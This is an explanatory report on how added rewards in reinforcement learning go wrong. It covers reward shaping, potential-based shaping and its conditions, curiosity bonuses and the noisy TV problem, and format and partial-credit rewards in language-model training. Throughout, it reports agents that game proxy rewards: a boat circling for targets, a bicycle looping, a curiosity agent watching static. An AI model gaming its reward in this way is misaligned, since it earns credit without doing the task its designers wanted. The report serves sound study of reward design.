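# Curiosity bonuses, shaping terms and format rewards: how rewards added to help learning go wrong

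## Task rewards, added bonuses and three known kinds of reward error

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards behaviour that earns more. Designers often add extra rewards to help it learn, but sometimes the program collects these and neglects the task. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players score points by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored 20 percent more on average than human players.

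### States, policies and values

A small example in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates the basic terms. The game has a column of five squares and ends at the top or bottom square. Entering the bottom square, the goal, gives a reward of 1, and all other rewards are 0. The square the program occupies is its *state*, and a move up or down is its *action*. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, for each state. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The *return* is the sum of the discounted rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected return from following the policy from that state. The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action first and following the policy afterwards. An *optimal policy*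 is one whose value no other policy exceeds in any state.

With γ = 0.9 and optimal play after the first move, stepping down from the square just above the goal has a Q-value of 1. Stepping down from the middle square has a Q-value of 0.9, and stepping up from it only 0.73, because the program then has to come back down. At γ = 0, only the reward for the next move counts, so both directions from the middle square have a Q-value of 0. At γ = 1, both have a Q-value of 1, since a delay doesn't reduce the reward.

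*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same terms apply to language models. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the policy is the model itself. Nearly all reinforcement learning on language models sets γ to 1, and the reward usually comes once, at the end of the answer.

In this report, the *task reward*, R, is the reward that expresses what the designer wants. A *bonus*, F, is anything added to help the program learn, whether positive or negative, and β is its weight. The program trains on R + βF, its *proxy reward*. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward at the expense of the task reward.

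A small bonus is enough to cause this in the column of squares. Suppose the designer adds a reward of β each time the program enters the middle square, to encourage progress. A program that starts one square above it and walks straight down receives β at once and the goal's reward of 1 two steps later, for a return of β + 0.81. A program that keeps stepping on and off the middle square forever receives β every second move, for a return of β/(1 − 0.81). When β exceeds 0.19, the second return is higher, and the optimal policy never reaches the goal. With γ = 0.99, which gives later rewards more weight, the threshold drops to about 0.02.

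CoastRunners is a more extreme case than the toy example. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe the targets as a shaping reward, a bonus that guides the boat towards the finish, and say that it changed the optimal policy to going in circles. That is a fair reading of the targets' purpose. But according to OpenAI, the game gave no direct reward for progress round the course, so the bonus was almost all of the reward the boat trained on.

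### The bonuses designers add

*Reward shaping* means adding bonuses to guide a learner. In its simplest form, the designer writes the bonus by hand, using knowledge of the task. For example, a program crossing a grid might get a small bonus for each step that brings it nearer the exit. Murphy warns that a football-playing program rewarded for touching the ball may learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win.

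*Intrinsic motivation* covers bonuses that come from the learner's own experience. Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, divides them into bonuses for novelty and bonuses for surprise. A count-based novelty bonus is roughly 1/√N for a state the program has visited N times, so it shrinks as the state becomes familiar. Random network distillation also rewards novelty, but without counting visits. It trains one neural network to imitate the output of a fixed, random network, and the bonus is the size of the imitation error, which stays large in places the program has seldom seen. Curiosity bonuses reward the program for errors in predicting the results of its own actions.

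*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) treats both shaping and intrinsic motivation as pseudo-rewards added to the original reward. A shaping term depends only on the state, the action and the next state, while an intrinsic bonus can depend on everything the learner has seen so far. The same state may therefore earn a large bonus early in training and almost none at the end.

An entropy bonus rewards a policy for having high entropy, which keeps it trying different actions. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the available actions. In Yuan's example, four actions with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 have an entropy of 1.28, and four equally likely ones have 1.39. According to the survey by Yang and colleagues, language models are sensitive to the bonus's weight, because too small a weight fails to stop the model settling prematurely on a narrow set of responses and too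 large a weight makes the output excessively random. Researchers have had strong results both with the bonus and without it.

Work on language models has introduced more kinds of added reward. A *format reward* is given for the form of an answer, whether or not the answer is right, and a simple pattern-matching rule can check that form. A *partial-credit reward* is given for meeting some of the conditions of success, such as passing three of the ten tests for a piece of code. A *process reward* scores each step of a solution, with or without a score for the final answer. Designers also add rewards for style, readability and suitable length.

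### Why reward anything but success

Success is often too rare to learn from. Booth, Knox and colleagues observe that a reward that exactly matches the true measure of a task, such as 1 for success and 0 otherwise, tends to be sparse. They also observe that experts in practice use trial and error to find a denser replacement.

This difficulty also arises in language-model training with GRPO (group-relative policy optimisation), a widely used method that samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each against the group's average. If every answer earns zero, none beats the average, and the group provides no signal for updating the model's parameters. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that had this problem on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs. Engineers had made the training run stable, but by step 146 only about 5% of attempts passed any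 test, and the model had gained no new ability to fix bugs.

How much a learner needs a bonus depends on how often it already succeeds without one. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a plain success-or-failure reward was enough for mazes, which the model solved fairly often before reward training. On the puzzle games FlowFree and Sokoban, where its success rate began near zero, the model learned little from the same reward, and partial credit gave it a signal it could learn from.

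The gains can look large. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model to carry out long jobs in a Linux terminal. A success-or-failure reward raised its score on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark from 43.8% to 47.2%, below the 49.4% from supervised training on worked examples. They then gave a reward of 1/20 for each check the model's work passed, and the score reached 64.0%. This later run also started from the supervised model, used different tasks and had a better-prepared value estimator, so we can't attribute the whole gain to partial credit. In experiments with a smaller model, partial credit also made sessions grow longer and longer, because the model kept working to pass more checks.

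A denser reward doesn't always help, either. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tested a small language model on a path-finding puzzle it never solved, a star-shaped graph with ten arms of length ten. Two methods that score intermediate steps both failed completely. These methods judge a step by how much it changes the chance of eventual success, which they estimate by letting a model continue from that step. If no continuation ever succeeds, every step scores zero, and the model gets no more guidance than it did from the sparse reward. Using a stronger model to make the estimates produced non-zero scores, but the learner's answers often degenerated into repeated characters. Adding easier graphs to the training, with five arms of length five, got the model to solve the hard ones without any bonus. This is only one model and one puzzle, but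 it shows that choosing better training problems can sometimes succeed where a denser reward fails.

So designers have a real reason to add F, but doing so carries a risk. Yang and colleagues write in their survey that each additional shaping term gives the policy another way to exploit the reward, and that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they offer fewer ways to do so.

### Misweighting, ontological error and scope error

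Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) pointed out in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that researchers had plenty of anecdotes about hacked rewards but little systematic work on when hacking happens. They deliberately designed a set of faulty rewards and sorted the faults into three kinds, which they explained with examples from road traffic.

*Misweighting* means the proxy includes the right goals but gives them the wrong relative importance. If a city wants short commutes and gentle acceleration (to limit carbon emissions), a proxy that gives acceleration too little weight will under-penalise emissions. An *ontological error* means the proxy and the true reward use different quantities for the same concept. For example, congestion might mean long average commutes or low average speed, and one can improve without the other. A *scope error* means the proxy measures the right thing over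 too narrow a range. A city that finds it too expensive to monitor every road might monitor only the highways, and so push congestion into local streets.

Pan and colleagues then made nine proxies across four simulated environments: motorway traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, the Atari game Riverraid, and insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes. They trained programs on each proxy and measured what they called the true reward, which corresponds to the task reward in this report. They mainly varied the size of the neural network, over two to four orders of magnitude, to see what happens as the learner gets better at optimising.

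| Kind of error | Proxies tested | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Ontological | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 5 | 4 |

In five of the nine cases, the proxy led to misalignment, meaning a policy with low true reward. In four of those five, true reward dropped abruptly when the network passed a certain size and switched to a different kind of behaviour. The clearest example is a motorway where cars join from a ramp and the proxy rewards average speed instead of short commutes. Smaller networks learned to merge the cars they controlled, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped those cars on the ramp. The far more numerous cars on the main road no longer had to brake, so average speed rose, but the stopped cars made the average commute much longer.

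Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the proxy and the true reward across sample runs, and found hacking even where the correlation was clearly positive. Only the motorway proxy just described had a negative correlation, so most of these proxies were not bad from the start.

The counts are less reliable than the pattern. Nine hand-built cases, only one of them a scope error, are too few to show which kind of mistake is most dangerous. The counts also depend on how the learner is made stronger. The table lists under-penalising jerky movement in Riverraid as harmless, but when Pan and colleagues trained a program on that proxy for longer, its true reward eventually fell. In the insulin case, the "true" reward is the expected cost of treatment to a patient who is short of money, while the proxy is the patient's health risk, so a richer patient might reasonably prefer the proxy.

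The three definitions are now best treated as history and useful vocabulary. Later work divides the subject differently. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) sorts cases by where the exploit occurs, from surface features such as an answer's formatting, through the model or judge that does the scoring, to the tests and tools around it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed reward signals from environments with too few constraints, but acknowledges that the boundary is unclear.

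None of the three definitions mentions a term that the designer added only to help the program learn. Each compares a correct statement of what the designer wants with an incorrect one. A curiosity bonus is neither, since a designer who rewards a boat-racing program for novelty does not want novelty from the race itself. Among the nine proxies, the closest example is a penalty for shooting in Riverraid, which Pan and colleagues classified as an ontological error. Two years earlier, Krakovna and colleagues had listed badly designed shaping as a separate source of misspecification. Is a misleading bonus a separate kind of error, or is it one of the three known kinds? Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that bonuses of one particular form leave the optimal policies unchanged. Is that guarantee enough to make an added term safe?

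## The potential-based guarantee and its conditions

Two bonuses from the 1990s, one for a bicycle and one for a football robot, failed in much the same way as the boat in the lagoon. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting the bonus when it moved nearer the goal and losing nothing when it moved away. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their diagnosis that the behaviour was "actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

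The football robot comes from David Andre and Astro Teller. According to *Examples of AI’s behaving badly*, an online collection of anecdotes, they rewarded the robot for touching the ball, because possession matters in football. It learned to stay beside the ball and "vibrate", touching it as often as possible. The story rests on a personal communication to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, so the bicycle is the better evidence. (Anecdotes also drift: the same collection has the bicycle riding in "tiny" circles.)

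Both bonuses rewarded the program for entering a good situation but didn't penalize it for leaving, so any loop that left and came back earned extra reward. CoastRunners had the same flaw, because the boat earned points for each target it hit and lost none when the target reappeared.

### A bonus that cancels around every loop

The remedy is to charge for leaving exactly what the program received for arriving. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*. For a move from state s to state s', the bonus is

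F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

They proved that a policy is optimal for R + F if and only if it is optimal for R. This property, called *policy invariance*, holds for any Φ, even a poorly chosen one.

To see why, add up the bonuses along a route s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each one as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second −γΦ(s₁). The second contributes +γ²Φ(s₂) and the third −γ²Φ(s₂). Every potential between the two ends cancels, a pattern that mathematicians call a telescoping sum. After N moves, the total is

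γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

If the task never ends, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, then the first term shrinks to zero and the total bonus is −Φ(s₀). The program can't choose its starting state, so it can't raise that total.

The same sum gives the effect on Q-values. Whatever action the program takes first from state s, and whatever policy it follows afterwards, its bonuses add up to −Φ(s). So the new Q-value is

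Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

The bonus lowers the optimal Q-value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays best. Klassen's slides derive this from the Bellman equation, which sets an action's optimal Q-value equal to its expected immediate reward plus γ times the best Q-value in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging gives the Bellman equation for the task with the bonus added.

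The identity holds for every policy, so it also preserves near-optimal ones. A policy whose return is 0.05 below the best possible on R + F is also exactly 0.05 below the best possible on R.

The argument also holds when outcomes are random. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, proves it again using the expected discounted number of times a policy visits each state. Every visit after the start adds Φ(s) on arrival and subtracts it on departure, so these terms cancel. Only the potentials of the starting states remain, and the policy doesn't affect those.

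*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) connects the result to physics, where the word "potential" comes from. The energy it takes to climb a hill depends on the heights of the bottom and the top, not the path. A hiker who returns to the starting point has gained no height, however long the walk.

### Three steps from the goal

Suppose an agent is in a corridor, three steps from a goal worth 1, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Walking straight to the goal earns a discounted return of 0.9² = 0.81 from the task reward alone, since that reward comes on the third step.

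Suppose the bonus is instead 1 for each step closer and 0 for each step back, as in the bicycle experiment. Walking to the goal then earns bonuses of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, for a return of 3.52. Stepping forward and back forever earns 1 on every second move, for a return of 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26, so the optimal policy never enters the goal.

In the potential-based version, Φ is minus the distance to the goal, so it is −3 at the start and 0 at the goal. The first step closer gives a bonus of 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2, the next 1.1 and the last 1. The discounted bonuses add up to 3.00, and the reward at the goal brings the return to 3.81. A program that loops gets 1.2 for stepping forward and then −0.7 for stepping back. After discounting, each round trip adds 1.2 − 0.63 = 0.57, and an endless series of them adds up to 0.57/0.19 = 3.00.

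| Behaviour | Task reward only | With 1 per step closer | With Φ = −distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 0.81 | 3.52 | 3.81 |
| Step forward and back forever | 0 | 5.26 | 3.00 |
| Stand still forever | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |

In the last row, a program that stands still at the start receives a bonus of 0.9 × (−3) + 3 = 0.3 on every move, although it makes no progress. If it stands there forever, its discounted bonuses add up to 0.3/0.1 = 3.00, the same total as for the other two behaviours. Walking to the goal therefore keeps its original lead of 0.81.

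Leaving γ out of the formula can change which behavior is best. Suppose a designer uses the plain difference Φ(s') − Φ(s), and Φ is 0 everywhere except on one side square next to the start, where it is 2. Stepping onto that square adds 2 to the reward, and stepping off subtracts 2. The subtraction comes one move later, so it is discounted to 1.8, and each round trip gains 0.2. Repeating the trip forever is worth 0.2/0.19 = 1.05, more than the 0.81 for walking to the goal. With γ included, stepping onto the square adds only 1.8, so the round trip gains nothing.

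The size of the bonus doesn't affect the optimal policy, because multiplying F by any weight β gives another potential-based bonus, with potential βΦ. A potential-based bonus therefore has no threshold like the one in the previous section's column of squares, where a bonus for entering the middle square became harmful once β passed 0.19.

### Choosing the potential

The theorem allows any Φ, but some are far more useful than others. Klassen points out that the ideal choice is the optimal value of each state. In the corridor, that means potentials of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 on the three squares before the goal, and 0 at the goal. Each step closer then has a total reward of 0, and a step back from the second square has a total reward of −0.171, so a program that looked only one move ahead would act correctly.

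A designer who knew those values would not need to train a program, so in practice Φ is a rough guess at them. Ng and colleagues tried this on a square grid where each move earns a reward of −1 and goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8, and otherwise in a random one. A program should make about 0.8 squares of progress per move, so they set Φ to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. They also tried a potential half that size, in case they had been too confident in the first guess. In a harder version, the program had to collect numbered flags in order before reaching the goal, and the potential rose with each flag. They reported that such potentials can cut learning time substantially.

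The flags show how to reward subgoals without creating a loop. The program's state includes which flags it already holds, so it can't collect the same flag twice. The football robot needs a different kind of potential because it can lose the ball and win it back. Its potential would be higher when it has the ball, and losing the ball would take away the reward for winning it, so vibrating would earn nothing over time.

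### No other form is safe in every task

The theorem also has a converse. For any bonus that lacks the potential form, there are some *dynamics* (the probabilities of reaching each state after each action) and some task reward for which adding the bonus makes a policy optimal that is not optimal for the original task. Ng and colleagues warn that such bonuses can lead to worse policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal name for a task made up of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. They set aside one harmless change, multiplying all the rewards by a positive constant. A bonus without the potential form may still be harmless in the task the designer actually has.

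The reason is that, as Jenner and colleagues prove, a bonus must have the potential form if every endless route from a given state earns the same total bonus. So if a bonus lacks that form, two routes from some state earn different totals. In a task where the program can choose between those routes, the task reward may favour the one with the smaller bonus, but by less than the difference in bonuses. The program then earns more overall by taking the route that is worse for the task.

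The corridor shows how a bonus that isn't potential-based can be safe in one task and not in another. If the payment for a step closer drops from 1 to 0.1, still with no charge for stepping back, walking to the goal is worth 1.08 and repeatedly stepping forward and back from the start is worth only 0.53. Any payment below about 0.27 leaves the direct route optimal from every square, so the bonus does no harm.

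But suppose the last step into the goal succeeds only one time in twenty, and a failed attempt leaves the program where it was and earns no bonus. From the square next to the goal, trying until it succeeds is worth 0.055/0.145 = 0.38, while stepping back and forward forever is worth 0.09/0.19 = 0.47. The same bonus of 0.1 now keeps the program out of the goal only because the dynamics have changed. A potential-based bonus would have shifted both values by the same amount, leaving their order unchanged.

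A designer who knows the dynamics can therefore choose from a wider set of bonuses. For example, Grześ points out that a bonus whose expected value is the same for every action in every state can't change the policy in a task that never ends, whatever its form. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) characterises the full set of reward changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies. But people often use reinforcement learning because they don't know the dynamics well enough to check a bonus this way.

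Jenner and colleagues consider a designer who knows that certain moves are impossible, such as a robot passing through a wall, but knows nothing else about the dynamics. The potential form is still the only safe one, provided that whenever one state can lead to two others, different actions could lead to each. This result is stronger than the original, which required safety under all dynamics, including impossible ones.

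### A bonus as a starting guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains what a potential-based bonus does during learning. The proof concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated Q-values and corrects one entry after each move. The correction is a fraction of the error, which is

reward + γ × (best estimate in the next state) − (current estimate).

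One learner receives the bonus and starts with every estimate at 0. Another receives no bonus, but its estimate for each state s starts at Φ(s). Suppose both take their first step closer in the corridor, from distance 3 to distance 2. The learner with the bonus has an error of 1.2 + 0 − 0 = 1.2. The one without has an error of 0 + 0.9 × (−2) − (−3) = 1.2. Wiewiora proves by induction that as long as both learners have the same experiences, they make the same corrections, and their estimates for each state always differ by exactly Φ(s).

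They also choose actions in the same way if their choices depend only on the differences between the Q-values in a state. Most of the usual rules meet this condition: always taking the action with the highest estimate, taking it except for occasional random moves, and softmax, which gives higher-valued actions higher probabilities. A rule that depends on the absolute size of the estimates would break the equivalence.

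This makes the guarantee more intuitive, because a starting guess influences what the learner tries early on, and experience gradually corrects it. A bonus for every step closer, with no penalty for stepping back, changes what the learner is trying to estimate, so more experience makes the learner better at collecting the bonus instead of correcting its effect.

Wiewiora extends the result from Q-learning to Sarsa, the algorithm used for the bicycle, and to related methods, but the result still assumes a table with a separate entry for each state and action. For such a table, Wiewiora recommends setting the initial values instead of changing the rewards. A continuous range of states has no such table, and Wiewiora thought shaping might still help there.

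A poor starting guess can also slow learning. If the initial estimates are below the true values, the number of steps a learner needs to first reach the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the task. In deterministic environments, it grows only polynomially if the estimates start too high. The 0.3 for standing still in the corridor can cause this problem on a small scale. Suppose a learner always takes the action with the highest estimate, and its first move is into a wall. It receives 0.3, so its estimate for that action rises above the others, which are still 0, and it walks into the wall again. Without some random exploration, it never leaves, even though the optimal policy is still to walk to the goal.

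A perfect planner gets no help from the bonus. Grześ makes this point about R-max, an algorithm that builds a model of its environment and computes the best policy for that model. R-max treats every state it hasn't sampled enough as an ending with the highest possible value, which draws it towards unexplored places. The potentials of familiar states cancel out of its calculations, so only those of unfamiliar states can change where it goes next.

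### Where the episode ends

The telescoping sum left a term γᴺΦ(s_N), which vanished because the task went on forever. Most training instead runs in *episodes* that stop when the program reaches a final state or runs out of time, so the term stays in the total. Since the program's actions affect where the episode ends, they also affect the total bonus.

Nonzero potentials at exits can change which choice scores best. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a program is one step from two exits, starting in a state with a potential of 0. Exit L gives a task reward of 1 and has a potential of 0. Exit R gives no task reward and has a potential of 2. The bonus adds nothing to L and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to R, so R's total is 1.8 and L's is only 1. Grześ's example uses task rewards of 100 and 0, with potentials of 10 and 1,000, and the wrong exit has the higher total for any γ above 10/99.

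This is consistent with the theorem, because Jenner and colleagues treat a final state as one that leads back to itself forever. Under that assumption, a program that chose R would receive 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 on every later move. Discounted to the start, these penalties total −1.8, which exactly cancels the gain. But real training stops at the exit, so the program keeps the 1.8 and never receives the penalties.

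Grześ had earlier suggested setting the bonus for the final move to zero, but later found that this doesn't work. Suppose that each exit lies behind a door, and that the door to R has a potential of 2. The program receives a bonus of 1.8 for reaching that door, and if the final move has no bonus, it keeps the 1.8. The problem is fixed by setting the potential of the final state to zero and calculating the bonus as usual. The last move to R then has a bonus of −2, which is −1.8 after discounting, so the bonuses along the whole route add up to zero.

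Giving every final state the same non-zero potential works only when γ = 1, because with discounting the end term also depends on when the program arrives. Suppose one exit gives a reward of 1 after one step and another gives 1.2 after two steps. At γ = 0.9, the slower exit is better, by 1.08 to 1. If both exits have a potential of 2, the end term adds 1.8 to the quick exit but only 1.62 to the slow one, so the quick exit now has the higher total, 2.80 to 2.70.

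For a similar reason, adding a constant to every reward is harmless in a task that never ends but risky in one that does. A constant c per move is a potential-based bonus with potential −c/(1 − γ) in every state. In a task that ends, the potential would have to be zero in the final state for the guarantee to hold. If the designer instead adds c on every move, including the last, a positive c rewards the program for prolonging the episode, and a negative c rewards it for ending the episode quickly.

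If a time limit ends a training episode after 200 moves, the state where the episode stops also counts as final for that episode, so its potential must be zero there. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

The end term can also lead several learners to a bad outcome. Grześ describes a game in which two players make two rounds of choices and finish with a payoff of 10, 9 or −10. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither player gains by changing course alone. Without shaping, the route to −10 is not an equilibrium, because the first player can do better by changing only the opening move. But it becomes one if the final state worth −10 has a large enough potential.

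### What else the guarantee requires

The theorem compares two tasks that have the same states, actions, dynamics and discount factor, and differ only in their rewards. It doesn't apply if the designer also ends the episode as soon as the program earns a bonus, or calculates the bonus with one γ and trains with another.

The guarantee is also limited to which policies are optimal and, through the shift in Q-values, how far every other policy falls short. It does not cover which policy a learner will have reached when training stops, and many learners never reach the optimum.

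Finally, the 1999 theorem requires the potential to be a fixed function of the state. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that in current systems the guidance often changes during training, as value estimates improve and novelty wears off. The 1999 theorem does not cover novelty bonuses. Later theorems cover some potentials that change over time or depend on history, under extra conditions.

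## Curiosity bonuses and the noisy TV

In the corridor, the designer fixed every bonus before training began. A curiosity bonus instead shrinks as the program gets used to a place, so the program explores it and moves on. This goes wrong when something stays surprising however long the program looks at it. The standard example is a television showing static, so researchers call the failure the *noisy TV problem*.

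### Three ways to measure novelty

The simplest curiosity bonus is count-based and equals 1/√N after N visits to a state. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) also mentions a bonus of 1/N, which fades faster. On the hundredth visit, it gives 0.01 instead of 0.1.

Counting stops working when the state is a picture. Even a 42-by-42 image with eight shades of grey has 8¹⁷⁶⁴ possible forms, so nearly every frame is new and N rarely gets past 1. The usual workaround is a *pseudo-count*, which Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, compute from a model of how common each image is. The model gives the current frame a probability ρ, and after one more round of training on that frame it gives a higher probability ρ'. The pseudo-count is

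N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ') / (ρ' − ρ),

and the bonus is 1/√N̂. If the probability rises from 3.03% to 4%, N̂ is 3 and the bonus is 0.58. An ordinary count would give the same answer if 3 of the 99 earlier frames had matched this one. But the model can also give a positive count to a frame it has never seen, if similar frames are common.

*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) instead bases the bonus on prediction error. After each move from s to s', an encoder network turns the two images into short lists of numbers called features, φ(s) and φ(s'). An inverse model takes both lists and predicts which action the program took. A forward model takes φ(s) and the action and predicts φ(s'). The bonus is proportional to the squared distance between the predicted and actual φ(s').

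The inverse model is meant to filter out irrelevant detail. Pathak and colleagues give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. A program that tried to predict every pixel would never learn to predict the leaves, so it would keep earning a bonus for looking at them. But the leaves don't help the inverse model infer which way the program moved, so an encoder trained on that task doesn't need to represent them.

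They tested this in a nine-room 3D maze. The goal was 270 steps from the start, and a program always learned to reach it with the bonus but never without it. They then replaced 40% of the program's view with white noise. The bonus still led to a perfect score, while a version that predicted raw pixels did much worse.

Random network distillation (RND) trains one network to copy the output of a fixed random one and does not predict the future. To check that the copying error tracks novelty, Burda and colleagues trained the copying network on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with a few examples of another digit. Its error on new images of that other digit fell as they added more examples of it.

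### The part of the error that never falls

Suppose the program is trying to predict a number whose average is m and whose variance is σ², and its prediction is p. Its expected squared error is

(m − p)² + σ².

Training moves p towards m, so the first term shrinks to zero. The second term comes from chance, so training doesn't change it. For a fair coin scored as 0 or 1, the best possible prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 on every toss. A curiosity bonus is supposed to reward the first term, but the program can measure only their sum.

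Prediction error can also stay high for reasons other than chance. Burda and colleagues list four sources of error in their RND paper: too little data, randomness, a model that lacks the information or capacity to make the prediction, and training that fails to find the best model. Only the first is a sign of novelty. For example, a small network can't predict a screen driven by a pseudo-random number generator any better than it predicts static, even though the screen is deterministic.

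According to *BAMDP Shaping*, watching a noisy TV produces high prediction error but no valuable information. Reversing the bonus doesn't help, because a program rewarded for accurate predictions may sit in front of a blank wall.

### A television in a maze

The noisy TV began as a thought experiment. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) built one. The study used a 3D maze with nine rooms, and the program started in the room farthest from the goal. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing, and it received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. With the task reward alone, it didn't find the goal in any trial. With a prediction-error bonus added, it typically learned to reach the goal every time.

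They then put a television in the maze and gave the program an extra action that switched it to a random channel. Learning became drastically slower, whether the features came from an inverse model or a random network. Some runs still learned to reach the goal consistently if training went on long enough. The paper shows the size of the delay in its curves but doesn't give a number.

Pathak and colleagues had also used inverse-model features, and white noise covering 40% of the view did no harm. The results probably differ because the program could control the television but not the white noise. A sudden change of channel is good evidence of which action the program just took, so training pushes the encoder to represent the screen. The program can then create surprises at any time by changing the channel.

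Burda and colleagues built the maze because they saw no such effect in that study's ordinary games. In the RND paper, however, they found one in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where a player must cross many dangerous rooms to find a few rewards. Their version of the game sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so a program at the edge of a room couldn't predict whether one more step would take it into the next room. With a prediction-error bonus, the program ended up going back and forth between two rooms.

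| Game | No bonus | Prediction-error bonus | RND bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the prediction-error bonus was worse than no bonus. In Venture, the same bonus raised the score from 0 to 1,712, so how much it helps depends heavily on whether the game contains something like a noisy TV.

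### What watching forever is worth

Suppose γ = 0.99 and β = 0.1, and a television gives an unremovable prediction error of 1 on every step. The program has learned everything else, so nothing else earns a bonus. Watching forever is worth

0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10.

A goal that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode after 20 steps has a discounted value of 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. The optimal policy is to keep watching the TV. The designer has to reduce β below about 0.008 to make the goal the better choice.

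That threshold depends on the distance to the goal. From the hardest starting room in Pathak and colleagues' maze, the goal is 350 steps away, so it is worth only 0.03 and β has to be below 0.0003. A designer who doesn't know where the goal is can't calculate a safe β in advance.

A smaller β also weakens the bonus for places that are worth exploring. At β = 0.008, seeing a new room with a prediction error of 1 earns the program 0.008 instead of 0.1. If each move carries a fuel penalty of 0.01, the bonus doesn't make up for even one step taken to see that room.

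Before the program has found the goal, lowering β doesn't help it choose between the television and a new room, because both earn only bonuses. Suppose a new room is 20 steps away and its error starts at 1 and halves on every step. Its bonuses are worth about 1.6β and the television's are worth 100β, so the television is worth about sixty times as much whatever β is. This calculation describes the best policy for the proxy reward, which learners don't always follow. The programs in the real maze sometimes left the television.

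Separate discount factors can help with distant goals. Burda and colleagues estimated the values of the task reward and the bonus with separate outputs, which let them discount each differently. In Montezuma's Revenge, raising the task reward's γ from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the score, but raising the bonus's γ as well made it worse. In the example above, a goal 350 steps away would be worth 0.70 at a γ of 0.999, so the threshold for β would rise from 0.0003 to 0.007.

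### Dancing with skulls

RND removes one cause of the noisy TV problem, randomness in the prediction target. The random network always gives the same output for the same image, so a second network can in principle learn to copy it exactly. But programs trained with RND still wasted time.

Burda and colleagues noticed that once their program had collected all the task reward it could reliably get, it often settled into playing with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, walked between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They called this "dancing with skulls". They tentatively suggest that dangerous situations are hard to get into and so are rarer in the program's experience than safe ones, which would keep the copying error there high.

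This distraction involves no noise. It may have done little harm, since the program had already taken the rewards it knew about, and Burda and colleagues describe the behaviour without measuring its effect. Their bonus also continued past the end of each game, with good reason, because a program whose bonuses stop when it dies may become too cautious to try anything difficult. But this also gives the program less reason to avoid danger. They didn't do the same with the task reward, because a program could then pick up a reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat.

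In the maze study, Burda and colleagues also trained a program to play Pong on curiosity alone. Its rallies kept getting longer while its score levelled off, because it was keeping the ball bouncing instead of playing to win points. When curiosity-trained programs played both sides, the rallies eventually became so long that the game emulator broke down and began cycling through random background colours.

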